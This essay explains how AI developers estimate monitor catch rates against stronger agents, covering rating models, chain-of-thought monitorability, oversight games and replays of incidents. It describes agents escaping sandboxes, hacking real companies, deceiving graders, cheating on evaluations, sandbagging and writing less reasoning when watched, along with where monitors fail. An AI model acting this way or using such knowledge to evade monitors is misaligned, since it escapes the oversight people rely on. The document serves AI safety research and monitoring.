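One measure of ability is the Elo rating, used in chess, where a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning. The website Chatbot Arena rates models in the same way, using people's votes on which of two models' answers is better. The votes partly reflect people's taste in style, so the ratings are a rough guide to ability.

A general capability index combines a model's scores on many benchmarks into one number. The research group Epoch AI publishes one, the Epoch Capabilities Index.

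A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a given reliability, usually 50% or 80%, where length is the time a human expert would need. AISI uses time horizons to track cybersecurity skills. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026), AISI estimated in November 2025 that the horizon was doubling every 8 months, and revised this to 4.7 months in February 2026. If a developer keeps the same monitor for a year while its agents improve, the agents' horizon grows 2.8-fold with an 8-month doubling time and 5.9-fold with a 4.7-month one. Two models released soon afterwards, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, exceeded both trends.

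Time horizons have limits too. ITPro's *AI is getting better at security* (2026) reports that AISI calls them inexact predictors, because AI struggles with some tasks that people do quickly and easily completes others that people find hard. The tasks can also be too easy to measure a model's horizon. AISI's longest task would take an expert 12 hours, and the two new models nearly always completed the longest tasks, even with a cap on how much text they could process. Without the cap, AISI could not have calculated a horizon.

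### The rating model

Researchers can rate monitors and attackers against each other in the same way as chess players. The model has one equation:

log-odds of a catch = monitor strength − attacker strength + environment

The odds of a catch are the catch rate divided by the miss rate, so a 90% catch rate means odds of 9 to 1. A logarithm converts these odds to points on the chess scale, where adding 400 points multiplies the odds by ten. The environment term covers whatever makes harm easier or harder to spot in a given setting, including the threshold. If a monitor catches 90% of attacks by an agent of equal strength, the environment term is 400 × log₁₀(9), or about 382 points.

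Suppose the attacker then gains 200 points and the monitor stays the same. The odds of a catch fall from 9 to 2.8, a catch rate of 74%. With a 400-point gain, the odds are 0.9 and the catch rate is 47%. With an 800-point gain, the odds are 0.09 and the catch rate is 8%. The table repeats the calculation for other starting rates.

| Catch rate at equal strength | Attacker 200 points ahead | 400 ahead | 800 ahead |
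|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 24% | 9% | 1% |
| 90% | 74% | 47% | 8% |
| 99% | 97% | 91% | 50% |
| 99.9% | 99.7% | 99% | 91% |

The monitors in the last two rows are hard to tell apart when tested against an agent of equal strength. In a test of 180 independent attacks, the 99% monitor has a 16% chance of missing none and the 99.9% monitor has an 84% chance, so a clean result is compatible with either. Against an agent 800 points stronger, however, the first catches half the attacks and the second catches nine in ten. A test of ordinary size therefore can't measure today's catch rate precisely enough to predict the rate against a much stronger future agent.

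The equation also doesn't specify how much a gain in general capability adds to each side's strength. If an attacker gains half a point of strength for each point of general capability, a 400-point lead over the monitor in general capability adds 200 points to the attacker's strength.

### Oversight games

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) had many models play both guard and attacker in four games. They rated each model separately in each role and compared these ratings with the models' Chatbot Arena ratings to measure how performance in each role changes with general capability. They expected a model's rating in a role to stay flat while the model is too weak to understand the game, then rise in a straight line as general capability increases, and finally level off once the model plays as well as the game allows. A simple counting game, in which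 models wrote programs to play against one another, showed this pattern.

| Game | The guard's job | Guard's rating as capability grows | Attacker's rating as capability grows | Nested oversight, 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Villagers identify a hidden enemy in discussion | Rises | Rises less steeply | 13.5% |
| Debate | A judge picks the correct side of an argument | Rises | Flat | 51.7% |
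| Backdoor Code | A reader finds a hidden flaw in a program | Rises slowly | Rises steeply | 10.0% |
| Wargames | A monitor keeps a fictional AI from escaping | Rises | Mostly flat | 9.4% |

The last column concerns nested oversight, in which a weak trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees one stronger still. Every step has to succeed, so the probabilities multiply. Assuming that strength rises point for point with general capability, the monitor with a 90% catch rate at equal capability succeeds 47% of the time when it oversees an agent 400 points ahead in one step. Two steps of 200 points succeed 74% × 74%, or 55%, of the time, but four steps of 100 points succeed only 49% of the time. If the catch rate at equal capability is 50% instead, a single step is best, succeeding 9% of the time compared with 6% for two steps.

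The percentages in the table assume that each game uses its best number of steps and that models lie exactly on the fitted lines. The figure for debate is less impressive than it looks, because a judge who guesses is right half the time. The percentages are also chances of winning a chain of games, not the share of harmful transcripts that a monitor flags.

Backdoor Code is the closest of the four games to ordinary monitoring. Attackers' ratings rose steeply with capability in this game because more capable models produced more working backdoors. An attacker lost if the guard caught its backdoor, but also if its program failed the ordinary tests or the backdoor didn't work. Once a backdoor worked, a more capable author was no more likely to get it past the guard. A miss rate that counts only working backdoors would therefore have stayed about level while the attackers' ratings climbed.

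Engels and colleagues caution that the games are simplified and that they prompted the attackers to deceive. In the wargames, models of different ability tended to use similar strategies, which may be why the stronger ones won no more often. An agent that could think of better strategies might win more often.

### Pairs of agents and monitors

METR's early work on monitorability measured the capability gap between agent and monitor by comparing their time horizons. Each agent received one of six main tasks and one of nine side tasks, which would take a person between about ten seconds and two hours. The catch rate rose with the monitor's capability and fell with the agent's. When the monitor couldn't see the agent's reasoning, the ratio of the agent's horizon to the monitor's was correlated with the share of runs in which the agent completed the side task without being flagged.

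The ratio of the agent's horizon to the monitor's is the natural measure because horizons grow by doubling. An agent with an eight-hour horizon is two doublings ahead of a monitor with a two-hour horizon, and a one-hour agent is also two doublings ahead of a fifteen-minute monitor. On a logarithmic scale, the ratio becomes a difference, like the difference between two ratings.

METR measured the share of all runs in which the agent completed the side task and the monitor missed it. This share rises as agents improve, because they complete more side tasks and the monitor may miss a larger fraction of the completed ones. The monitor's thresholds were also noisy, because only about six of the 120 harmless runs determined each one. Allowing for this noise widened some 95% intervals from at most about 10 percentage points to about 50.

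Another experiment in 2026 fitted the rating model to monitors directly. Six models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, each served as both monitor and attacker in the LinuxArena software jobs, which gave 36 pairs. The researchers set each threshold at 5% false alarms and tested on 60 harmless tasks and 60 attack tasks. In one round, all models got the same simple instructions for each role. In the other, an automated AI researcher used separate training tasks to improve the monitor's and attacker's instructions for each pair.

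They then subtracted each model's rating as an attacker from its rating as a monitor, and compared the difference with its Epoch index score. With simple instructions, the difference fell by 14 points for each point on the index, so attackers gained an advantage as models became more capable. With improved instructions, the difference rose by 16 points for each point on the index.

Suppose a model catches 80% of the attacks by a copy of itself. If its successor scores ten points higher on the index, the first slope predicts that the successor will catch 64% of the attacks by its own copy, and the second predicts 91%. The error bars are wide and both correlations are weak, so the data don't show whether attackers or monitors are improving faster. Still, they give a developer reason to distrust a trend measured with untuned prompts.

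In one pair, a person also gave the automated researcher suggestions for the monitor, which raised the monitor's rating by about 50 points. A three-point increase on the index would add about the same amount at the more favourable slope. Part of the apparent capability gap may therefore be a difference in how much work went into each side.

The slopes describe monitors and attackers that improve together. If a developer keeps its old monitor while its agents improve, its catch rate falls along the attackers' slope, with no gains from a better monitor to offset the fall.

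### What the agent's reasoning adds

A weak monitor's task is easier if it can read the agent's chain of thought, because it doesn't have to infer the purpose of each action. METR measured the effect by showing monitors the same kinds of run with and without the reasoning. Averaged over all monitors, access to the reasoning raised the catch rate against GPT-5 from 52% to 80%. METR first reported a gain of more than 50 percentage points and corrected it to 28 in July 2026. Against Claude Sonnet 4.5, the catch rate rose only from 72% to 78%, perhaps because METR had only summaries of that model's reasoning, or because monitors already caught it often without them.

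In the rating model, an increase from 52% to 80% corresponds to about 227 points, and an increase from 72% to 78% corresponds to about 56. These conversions are rough because they start from averages over monitors of very different strength, but they put the effect of seeing the reasoning on the same scale as capability. For GPT-5, seeing the reasoning made up for a capability gap of a little over 200 points.

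In *Monitoring Monitorability*, Guan, Wang and colleagues studied the same question at OpenAI with a broader set of tests. In some tests, they changed the agent's input, for example by adding a hint, and checked whether the monitor could tell that the change had influenced the answer. In others, the monitor had to judge whether the reasoning revealed the steps needed to solve a problem, or whether the agent had misbehaved. The score was the catch rate multiplied by the share of harmless cases that the monitor passed. A monitor that catches 90% and passes 95% scores 0.86, and one that flags half of all cases at random scores 0.25.

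Monitors that saw only the chain of thought did much better than monitors that saw only actions and final answers, and those that saw everything generally did best. Longer reasoning was usually easier to monitor. Guan and colleagues also gave a weak monitor more compute for each transcript from a strong agent. The monitor's score rose, and it rose more steeply when the monitor could see the chain of thought.

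A smaller model that reasons for longer can match a larger model that reasons briefly. The smaller model's reasoning is easier to monitor, but running it this way costs more because it uses more computing overall.

As something like a positive control, the team trained a model to write uninformative reasoning, and the score dropped sharply. When they put pressure only on particular topics, the score dropped on just one of thirteen evaluations, so a narrower suite could have missed the change. All the monitors were OpenAI models, which may be better at reading the reasoning of other OpenAI models. The team also didn't set the thresholds on ordinary traffic, so the scores can't be read as catch rates at a stated false-alarm rate.

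At that time the trend looked steady. In two of OpenAI's large training runs, the score rose early and then mostly held, apart from a noticeable dip midway through one. Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, reached a similar view of five models from several developers. On hard problems the models had solved, a grading model gave their reasoning at least 97% for legibility and at least 95% for including every step a reader would need. Emmons and colleagues warned that these scores measured how models reason by default, and couldn't replace tests on models that try to evade a monitor.

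### The help weakens

Reading an agent's reasoning helps only if the agent has to write down what it is planning. Researchers had counted on this for hard enough tasks, because an agent can't work through all the steps without writing them down. According to 凤凰网科技, AISI found that, without writing out any steps, GPT-6 Astra could solve problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the best earlier model in the test had managed problems of about 6 minutes. A harmful plan that takes no more thought than a 40-minute problem could now leave no trace in the chain of thought.

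Models have also gained control over the reasoning they do write. Researchers measure this by giving a model an instruction about its reasoning, such as to avoid a certain word. In March 2026, The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* reported that most models complied less than 10% of the time, and that GPT-5.4 did so 0.3% of the time over 10,000 characters of reasoning. OpenAI considered this a good sign. On a later version of the test, with reasoning of 750 to 1,250 tokens, GPT-5.5 complied in 1.7% of cases, GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1% and GPT-6 Astra in 60.9%, according to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'*. The odds of compliance therefore rose about ninetyfold from GPT-5.5 to GPT-6 Astra. GPT-5.4's figure isn't directly comparable with these, because control gets harder as the reasoning gets longer.

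The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* reports that OpenAI acknowledges a "substantial decrease" in how well Astra's chain of thought can be monitored. Monitors that saw the full context also did significantly worse than on GPT-5.6 Sol at most output lengths, so reading the actions as well did not make up for the loss. When OpenAI told Astra that a monitor was reading its reasoning, it sometimes wrote much less, and some successful simulated attacks contained no written reasoning. Google DeepMind has also reported that its Gemini 4 Argon is less monitorable than earlier versions.

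AISI's sandbox test, in which the monitor read only the actions, supports the same conclusion. An unnamed developer's model, code-named DERWENT, escaped the weakest sandbox without triggering an alarm in 32% of the attempts it carried out, less than Claude Mythos 5.2's 45% but more than twice the rate of any earlier model. In AISI's full report, Taylor and colleagues conclude that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

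*What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang et al., November 2026) followed OpenAI's models from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra. According to the Russian business magazine Инк, the study attributes the decline in monitorability to model architecture, training methods and efforts to save computing, as well as to greater ability. Understanding AI's *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem* describes one such architectural change, which lets a model compute for longer before it writes each token of reasoning. This seems to make models more capable, and it leaves a monitor less text to read for the same amount of thinking.

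Greater control over reasoning doesn't translate directly into a lower catch rate. In some of OpenAI's tests, models with more control were no better at getting past monitors, and the researchers treat control as an indirect indicator of risk. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) compared the two properties across twelve models and found that the relationship depends on the kind of control and the monitoring test. A rise in control from 16% to 61% is therefore a reason to measure the catch rate again, but the new rate can't be calculated from it.

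The rating model can still show how far the catch rate could fall. Suppose a monitor that reads everything catches 90% of attacks, and 227 points of its rating come from reading the chain of thought, as they did against GPT-5. If a new agent's reasoning gives the monitor no useful information, the catch rate falls to 71%. If the new agent is also 200 points stronger, it falls to 44%. A developer who extended the old curve would have accounted only for the agent's greater strength and predicted 74%.

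### Longer transcripts

More capable agents take on longer tasks, so their monitors have more to read. *Back to Basics* (Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2026 finding by Martin and Roger that monitors become less accurate as the amount of harmless material around a dangerous action grows. METR saw weaker monitors overlook side tasks more often in long transcripts. When GPT-3.5 Turbo was the monitor, 23% of the runs didn't fit in its context window, and METR gave each of those a suspicion score of zero.

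Most of these failures involved agents whose reasoning was visible, because the reasoning made the transcripts longer. The weakest monitors therefore lost some of the benefit of seeing the reasoning. METR plans to split long transcripts into pieces, and says this might considerably change its results for visible reasoning.

Part of the drop in detection on longer transcripts would remain even if the monitor performed equally well at every step. Suppose it scores each step separately and flags the transcript if any score passes a threshold. Harmless steps' scores follow a bell curve, and the one harmful step's score has the same spread but an average four standard deviations higher. To keep false alarms at 5% of transcripts, the developer has to raise the threshold as the number of steps grows. With the agent's skill at hiding and the monitor's ability unchanged, the monitor catches the harmful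 step 89% of the time in 20-step transcripts, 70% in 200-step transcripts, and 48% in 2,000-step transcripts.

A catch rate from short test tasks may therefore be too high for long ones, even without a capability gap. If the strongest agents in a test also write the longest transcripts, a fitted curve will combine the effects of capability and length, and a developer can't tell whether a better monitor or shorter transcripts would help more.

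Ben-Levi and colleagues studied how weak monitors fail. They tested six inexpensive models on 1,037 attack transcripts, with all reasoning removed, from Claude Opus 4.6, a markedly stronger agent. Each monitor first picked out suspicious steps and then judged only those. The team classified 1,200 misses. In 621, the monitor failed to notice the harmful action. In 273, it described the harmful action but judged it innocent, and in 272 it recognised the attack but scored it below the threshold. In the remaining 34, it found only part of the attack.

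Adding notes from conventional security software to the transcripts turned about a quarter of these misses into catches. At a 5% false-alarm rate, five of the six monitors had their best catch rate with the notes. So the gap in general capability doesn't determine the catch rate by itself, since a weak model with better tools can perform like a stronger monitor. The notes reduced failures of noticing much more than other kinds of misses, which left errors of judgment as the main remaining problem. Those may be harder to fix without a more capable model.

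### Where extrapolation fails

Using a single rating assumes that a stronger attacker gains equally on every kind of task. Suppose a monitor catches 99% of one kind of attack and 50% of another, so that it catches 74.5% overall on a test with equal numbers of both. If the attacker gains 400 rating points, the rating model predicts a catch rate of 23% when applied to the overall rate. Applied to each kind separately, it predicts 91% and 9%, which average 50%. The 23% estimate is too low for an attacker that uses both kinds equally and much too high for one that always picks the second.

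Real results vary in this way. In the experiment with 36 pairs, twelve ratings reproduced each model's average result, but some monitors did better or worse against a particular attacker than the two ratings implied. In AISI's sandbox test, the action monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complex actions, so the 45% for the weakest sandbox is little help in estimating the rates for the others. Researchers can add a term to the statistical model for each kind of side task, but they need enough attacks of that kind to estimate it.

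On some tasks, a better monitor may have no further evidence to find. METR distinguishes side tasks that change something in the environment, which a perfect monitor could in principle always detect, from tasks that an agent can do mostly in its reasoning. Deliberately underperforming on a test is of the second kind, because the transcript may not contain enough evidence to show whether the agent held back. On such tasks the catch rate can level off however strong the monitor becomes, and extrapolating a straight line from easier tasks would then overestimate the catch rate of stronger monitors.

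Refusals distort the slope. In METR's test, the agent o3-pro almost always refused several of the side tasks. Suppose an agent would evade the monitor 40% of the time if it tried, but refuses half the time. If the tester divides by all runs, the measured evasion rate is 20%, which makes the agent look about 170 points weaker than it is. Newer models may refuse more often because developers train them to, so a fitted line can flatten because attackers are less willing to try, even if their ability is still improving. If the next model refuses less, the monitor could miss its attacks much more often than the line predicts. Poor elicitation distorts the slope in the same way.

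New abilities are the hardest to allow for, because the curve is fitted to data from models that lacked them. Researchers who had data up to April 2026 gave a median forecast that models' time horizon without written reasoning could exceed 7 minutes by 2028, and expected about 30 minutes by the end of the decade. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* puts Astra's at probably 15 to 40 minutes. The forecast was reasonable given the models the researchers had seen, but Astra overtook it within months. The estimate for Astra is uncertain, with a full range of 8 minutes to an hour, because Astra solved nearly everything in the test.

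A catch-rate curve fitted to earlier models with visible reasoning would have gone wrong at the same point, because it had no term for an agent that could plan for half an hour without writing anything down. Engels and colleagues' three phases suggest a similar problem. If all the attackers are too weak to hide anything, the line is flat, just as it is for a task where greater ability doesn't help. METR's agents may have been too weak in this way, since most of them acted very suspiciously and few used a sophisticated strategy.

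### Reporting an extrapolated rate

A report of an extrapolated catch rate should include the measured rate it starts from. If a monitor catches 180 of 200 independent attacks by an agent of equal strength, the exact 95% interval is 85% to 94%. Under the rating model, this becomes 36% to 60% for an agent 400 points ahead. If the stronger agent's advantage could be anywhere from 300 to 500 points, the range widens to 24% to 73%. Reporting only the central figure of 47% would hide most of the developer's uncertainty, and even the wider range assumes that the model has the right form.

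The developer should name the capability measure, give both models' scores on it, and state the largest gap in the data. A forecast for a 400-point gap is much weaker if no tested agent was more than 150 points ahead of its monitor. The developer should also report the false-alarm rate, the typical length of the transcripts, the effort put into each model's instructions, and the share of attacks that the agent refused. It should show the curve for each kind of side task separately and state the worst one in the text.

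Evaluations should report the catch rate both with and without access to the agent's chain of thought, and a forecast for a much stronger agent should start from the rate without it. That rate is lower, but it doesn't depend on the agent continuing to write down its plans. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) lists five conditions that monitoring of reasoning depends on and proposes that developers publish an indicator for each. The conditions form a sequence, so when several indicators get worse at once, the earliest affected condition shows where monitoring first failed. Readers could then tell whether the catch rate is falling because the monitor is weak or because the reasoning no longer contains anything to catch.

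A developer can also test its forecasts. With results for six agents, it can fit the curve to the five weakest, predict the catch rate for the sixth and compare the prediction with the measurement. It can then publish a prediction for each new agent before testing it. A few accurate predictions wouldn't rule out a sudden jump, but a large error would show that the curve no longer holds. The developer would have to use the rate measured on the new agent and start a new curve from there.

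## Checking the estimate against deployed systems

Once an agent is in use, its developer has real transcripts as well as staged attacks, and a few of those transcripts may contain real misconduct. The developer can compare the predicted catch rate with how often the monitor caught that misconduct. But the monitor's flags show only the cases it caught. To calculate a rate, the developer also needs to know how many cases the monitor missed, and nobody has a list of them.

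Developers can test a monitor on incidents they already know about, review a random sample of the transcripts it let pass, or compare what two separate detectors found.

### Replaying known incidents

In a replay, the developer runs a monitor over the transcript of a known incident. People have studied the case, so the label is fairly reliable, and the transcript has no traces of a tester's instructions to misbehave.

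Anthropic replayed three incidents in September 2026. In each, a Claude model broke into real systems during a cybersecurity exercise that should have had no internet access. One was the Mythos 5 incident. In another, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with nearly the same name as its fictional target. In the third, an internal research model broke into the systems of unrelated third parties. The table shows how much of each agent's activity the monitors flagged.

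| Monitor | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.7 | Internal research model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline monitor, which reads transcripts afterwards | About 1% of actions | About 50% during the attack | Incident flagged |
| Auto-mode classifier, which checks actions before they run | 66% of actions | 55% of actions | 7% of actions |
| Cyber classifiers, which block hacking | Over 40% of turns | Over 40% of turns | Over 40% of turns |

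The offline monitor would probably have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated and the activity as allowed. Without the reasoning, it flagged about 50% of actions. The reasoning had the opposite effect in the internal research model's incident, which the monitor would probably have missed if the reasoning hadn't identified the harm the model had caused. Hiding the reasoning would therefore have let the monitor catch the first incident but probably made it miss the second. Running the monitor both with and without the reasoning would have caught all three incidents but raised more false alarms.

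The offline monitor caught two of the three incidents, which gives an exact 95% confidence interval of 9% to 99% for its per-incident catch rate. The cyber classifiers' figures are also hard to interpret, because the exercise itself consisted of hacking and so they flagged many turns before the models had reached the internet. Anthropic doesn't use these classifiers in such exercises because they flag so much.

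OpenAI's replay concerned a larger incident, in which agents taking a cybersecurity test at the company in July 2026 got out of their sandbox and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI hadn't been running its misalignment monitors on those tests, according to the Spanish-language technology site Diario TI. The company later expanded its monitoring and ran the new system over the recorded behaviour. In the replay, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents first left their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face, as NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents From Taking Unauthorised Actions* reports.

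That result is weaker evidence than it sounds, because OpenAI had expanded the system in response to this incident. If a developer revises a monitor until it catches a known incident, the monitor will pass a replay of that incident whatever its catch rate on others. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* acknowledges that the company's retrospective reviews got better at finding these types of behaviour "with the benefit of hindsight". Anthropic's replay has the same weakness where it covers newer monitors. The company reports that its blocking monitors catch the incidents reliably, but it built them recently, after the incidents, to detect sandbox escapes. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes some of the other changes Anthropic made in response.

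OpenAI found that the Hugging Face agents wrote very explicitly in their reasoning about trying to deceive the program that graded them, so a monitor that reads reasoning should do well on such transcripts. It may do much worse on an agent that writes less in its reasoning, as newer models have begun to do.

A replay also doesn't test what happens after an alert. In the real incident, a cybersecurity tool had alerted OpenAI on June 27, and the company missed or failed to act on several warning signs before the breach, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Diario TI reports that by late October, only alerts from frontier training could page someone at any hour. False alarms had led OpenAI to limit pages for most other traffic to working hours. An alert about a test on a Friday evening could then wait until Monday, longer than the 30-hour margin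 in the replay.

A failed replay is more informative than a successful one. If a monitor misses an incident even after its developer has studied the case, it clearly has a weakness. A success is stronger evidence if the developer replays the incident with the monitor as it was before anyone knew about the incident, or tests the current version on a later incident. OpenAI has one example of the second kind of test. In September, a model in a training run reached the internet from an environment that should have been isolated. The monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. This catch of a new escape adds only to the count of catches, because the same account could not have included an escape that the monitors missed.

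Griffin and colleagues call testing monitors on real behaviour "important but incomplete", partly because the incidents come from earlier agents. A developer can first observe the new agent in a more secure setting, but the agent may not act there as it will in its intended job. The most dangerous attacks may also have no precedent to replay.

### Reviewing what the monitor let pass

Replays use only the cases that came to light. To estimate how much the monitor misses, a developer can have someone closely examine a random sample of unflagged transcripts. An earlier section discussed random inspection as a way to guarantee some chance of a catch.

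OpenAI does this at the first layer of its system, a set of probes that use little compute. The probes pass most traffic, and OpenAI sends a random 5% of what they pass to the next layer, where an AI model reads the transcript. Diario TI reports that OpenAI does so because it is still assessing whether the probes detect unknown forms of misalignment.

Suppose that in one month reviewers confirm 100 real cases among the flagged transcripts and find two more in a 5% sample of the rest. Each case in the sample stands for 20, so the monitor missed about 40:

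catch rate = 100 / (100 + 2/0.05) = 100/140 = 71%

A count of two is too small to give a precise estimate. If sampled cases turn up at random at a steady rate, the exact 95% interval around that count runs from 0.24 to 7.2. Dividing these limits by 0.05 gives between 5 and 145 misses, so the catch rate could be anywhere from 41% to 95%. Even if the sample had contained no cases, the interval for the catch rate would still reach down to 58%.

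After ten such months, with 1,000 confirmed cases and 20 in the samples, the estimate would still be 71%, but the interval would narrow to between 62% and 80%. However, the agent and the monitor would have to stay the same for ten months, and developers replace both more often than that. OpenAI notes in its account of how it measures alignment that detecting rare failures may take a long period of observation, and that models are harder to compare when users, tasks and settings change.

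A developer can sometimes get a more precise estimate from the same amount of reading by sampling unevenly. It might review 32% of the tenth of unflagged transcripts with the highest suspicion scores and 2% of the rest, which still comes to 5% overall. Each case found in the first group then counts as about three in the estimate, and each case found in the second counts as fifty. This makes the estimate much more precise if most misses scored just below the threshold. If the misses are spread among the low scores, the estimate becomes less precise than with even sampling, because it depends heavily on whether the 2% sample happens to include one. Misconduct by an agent that is good at looking ordinary would probably get low scores, so uneven sampling is less useful for estimating how often the monitor misses such an agent, which is what the developer most needs to know.

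The reviewer makes errors too. At a million transcripts a month, a 5% sample is nearly 50,000 transcripts, which explains why OpenAI uses a model as the reviewer. If the model wrongly reports misconduct in 0.1% of them, it adds about 50 false cases to the two real ones. Counting them all as real would raise the estimate to over 1,000 misses and lower the estimated catch rate to 9%, so people have to confirm each case the model reports.

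Cases that the reviewer overlooks are harder to correct for. If the reviewer recognises 80% of the real cases in both the flags and the sample, the two errors cancel, and the estimate for the first layer remains 71%. But the cases that got past the first layer are presumably subtler. If the reviewer recognises 80% of the real cases among the flags but only 40% of those in the sample, the 100 confirmed cases represent 125, the two found in the sample represent 100 misses, and the true catch rate is 56%.

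Some of OpenAI's most sensitive traffic falls outside the sample. Frontier reinforcement learning runs and internal Codex traffic skip the probes and go straight to the model reviewer, according to NDTV Profit. This is better protection than a 5% sample, but it means the sample provides no estimate for that traffic. To estimate the reviewer's miss rate there, OpenAI would have to have something more reliable check a random share of what the reviewer clears. For customer traffic, OpenAI doesn't routinely send flagged cases to its human reviewers, so it lacks the confirmed cases needed for the first number in the formula.

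### Comparing two detectors

Ecologists estimate how many fish are in a lake by catching some, marking them, releasing them and catching a second batch. If half of the second batch have marks, the first catch included about half the fish in the lake. This method, called capture-recapture, also works with two detectors that examine the same traffic.

Suppose detector A finds 40 real cases, detector B finds 30, and 24 cases appear in both sets. A found 24 of B's 30 cases, so A's catch rate is about 80%. B found 24 of A's 40, so B's catch rate is about 60%. The estimated total is 40 × 30 / 24, or 50 cases. Together the detectors found 46, which leaves an estimated four that both missed. The exact interval for A's rate, from 24 successes in 30, is 61% to 92%.

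The calculation treats the cases B finds as a fair sample of all misconduct, which is true only if B is no more likely to find a case that A finds than one that A misses. Suppose there are 50 further cases that neither detector can detect. The counts stay at 40, 30 and 24, and the estimate for A stays at 80%, but A's true catch rate is 40% of the 100 cases.

Partial blind spots can also have this effect. Suppose each detector catches 90% of 50 easy cases and 10% of 50 hard ones, with independent errors within each group. Each detector finds about 50 of the 100 cases, and they have about 41 in common. The formula gives a catch rate of 82%, although the true rate is 50%. If a developer instead designs B to find what A misses, the two will overlap less than chance would predict, and the formula will underestimate A's catch rate.

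Anthropic's search for incidents is a small real example. Its first search, of roughly 141,000 transcripts, found three incidents. Anthropic later found a fourth, from January 2026, in a set of transcripts that the first search had missed. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and had Claude review the 9.2 million with such signs. This wider scan found the same four incidents and no others as severe. The first search had found three of these four, so its estimated catch rate is 75%, with an interval of 19% to 99%. The wider scan found all three of the first search's incidents, so the formula gives an estimate of zero incidents still missing.

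That zero is weak evidence. Anthropic already knew of all four incidents when it designed the wider scan, and both searches targeted unexpected internet access. Both lists could be missing incidents of another kind, or ones that Claude doesn't recognise as harmful.

Detectors are more likely to make independent errors if they use different evidence. OpenAI connected its agents to the Hugging Face breach after a security tool flagged unusual requests related to account identities, a method that doesn't involve reading the agents' reasoning. Hugging Face had meanwhile detected the intrusion from its own side, and the two companies had found the same stolen credentials. A transcript monitor and a monitor of network logs would be a much better pair for capture-recapture than two prompts for the same model. They would still share some blind spots, because an agent that subtly sabotages a piece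 of research may leave nothing unusual in the logs, and its transcript may look like honest work.

In a layered system, later layers mostly receive what earlier ones flagged, so the overlap between layers reflects the design and can't be used in the formula. The developer has to run both detectors on the same traffic and record their results separately before combining them. People also have to confirm the cases, since false alarms that only one detector raises make the overlap look too small.

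### Cases found by hand

People can replace the second detector. AISI used this approach for a monitor that looks for cheating in its cybersecurity tests, where a model must hack into a simulated system to find a hidden string of characters. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as reaching the goal by an unintended shortcut that is outside the task's scope or against its rules. Nobody prompted the models to cheat, so the cases are genuine misbehaviour, though in tests. The study covered five models with 475 runs each, according to Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it*, and all five cheated in some runs.

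The monitor read each run and labelled both the whole transcript and individual actions. AISI revised it several times to reduce false alarms, then estimated its miss rate by running it on examples of cheating that people had found by hand. For instance, if people had found 50 cases and the monitor flagged 45, the estimated miss rate would be 10%. If it then flagged 90 of a model's 475 runs, the corrected number of cheating runs would be 90 / 0.9 = 100.

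AISI treats its counts as lower bounds on attempted cheating rather than correcting them like this, because the monitor may have missed some. This is more cautious, because a correction would assume that the monitor misses other cases as often as it misses the hand-found ones. But people are likely to find the more obvious cases, which a monitor also detects more easily. Revising a monitor to raise fewer false alarms can also make it miss more cases. Strictly, the counts are lower bounds only if nearly all the flagged runs contain real cheating, so the claim also depends on the work on false alarms.

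Lower bounds are less useful for comparing models. AISI saw no clear relationship between a model's capability and how often it attempted to cheat. But, as with the flag counts in system cards, attempts could rise with capability without showing up in the results if the monitor catches a smaller share of stronger models' cheating. AISI warns that more capable models may put more effort into concealment. To rule out a hidden rise, evaluators would need to find enough cases by hand to estimate each model's miss rate.

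Asking the models about cheating would not have filled the gap, because they didn't consistently admit to it and described it as wrong less than half the time. Their reasoning often didn't mention the cheating.

### Inspectors who differ in skill

Capture-recapture needs two detectors to look at the same cases. Human reviewers are too expensive for that, so each usually reads a different batch. Economists have the same problem with tax audits, because the records contain only the violations that an examiner found, and some examiners find more than others. *Detection Controlled Estimation* (Feinstein, 1990) gives a method for estimating the violations that inspectors miss.

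The method models two things at once:

chance of a recorded violation = *v*(*x*) × *d*(*z*)

Here *v* is the chance that a case contains a violation, which depends on features *x* of the case, and *d* is the chance that the inspector detects it, which depends on features *z* of the inspector. For an AI agent, *x* might be the type of task and the permissions the agent had, and *z* the reviewer's experience or the model behind the monitor. The rate of recorded violations is the product of *v* and *d*, so someone who looked only at that rate might mistake a change in detection for a change in behaviour. Tax researchers use the method to calculate multipliers, which they apply to the evasion examiners found to estimate all evasion.

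Suppose a developer randomly assigns 10,000 transcripts to each of three reviewers, who find 80, 60 and 40 real cases of misconduct. Random assignment gives each reviewer about the same amount of misconduct to find, so their catch rates are in the ratio 4:3:2. But the counts fit high and low catch rates equally well. If the best reviewer catches everything, the rates are 100%, 75% and 50%, and 0.8% of transcripts contain misconduct. If the best reviewer catches only half, the rates are 50%, 37.5% and 25%, and the true share is 1.6%.

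To choose between them, a statistician has to assume mathematical forms for *v* and *d* and include factors that affect only one of the two. The level of the estimate then depends partly on those assumptions. Even without them, we can conclude that, apart from chance variation, the weakest reviewer catches at most half of the misconduct, because another reviewer found twice as much in comparable traffic.

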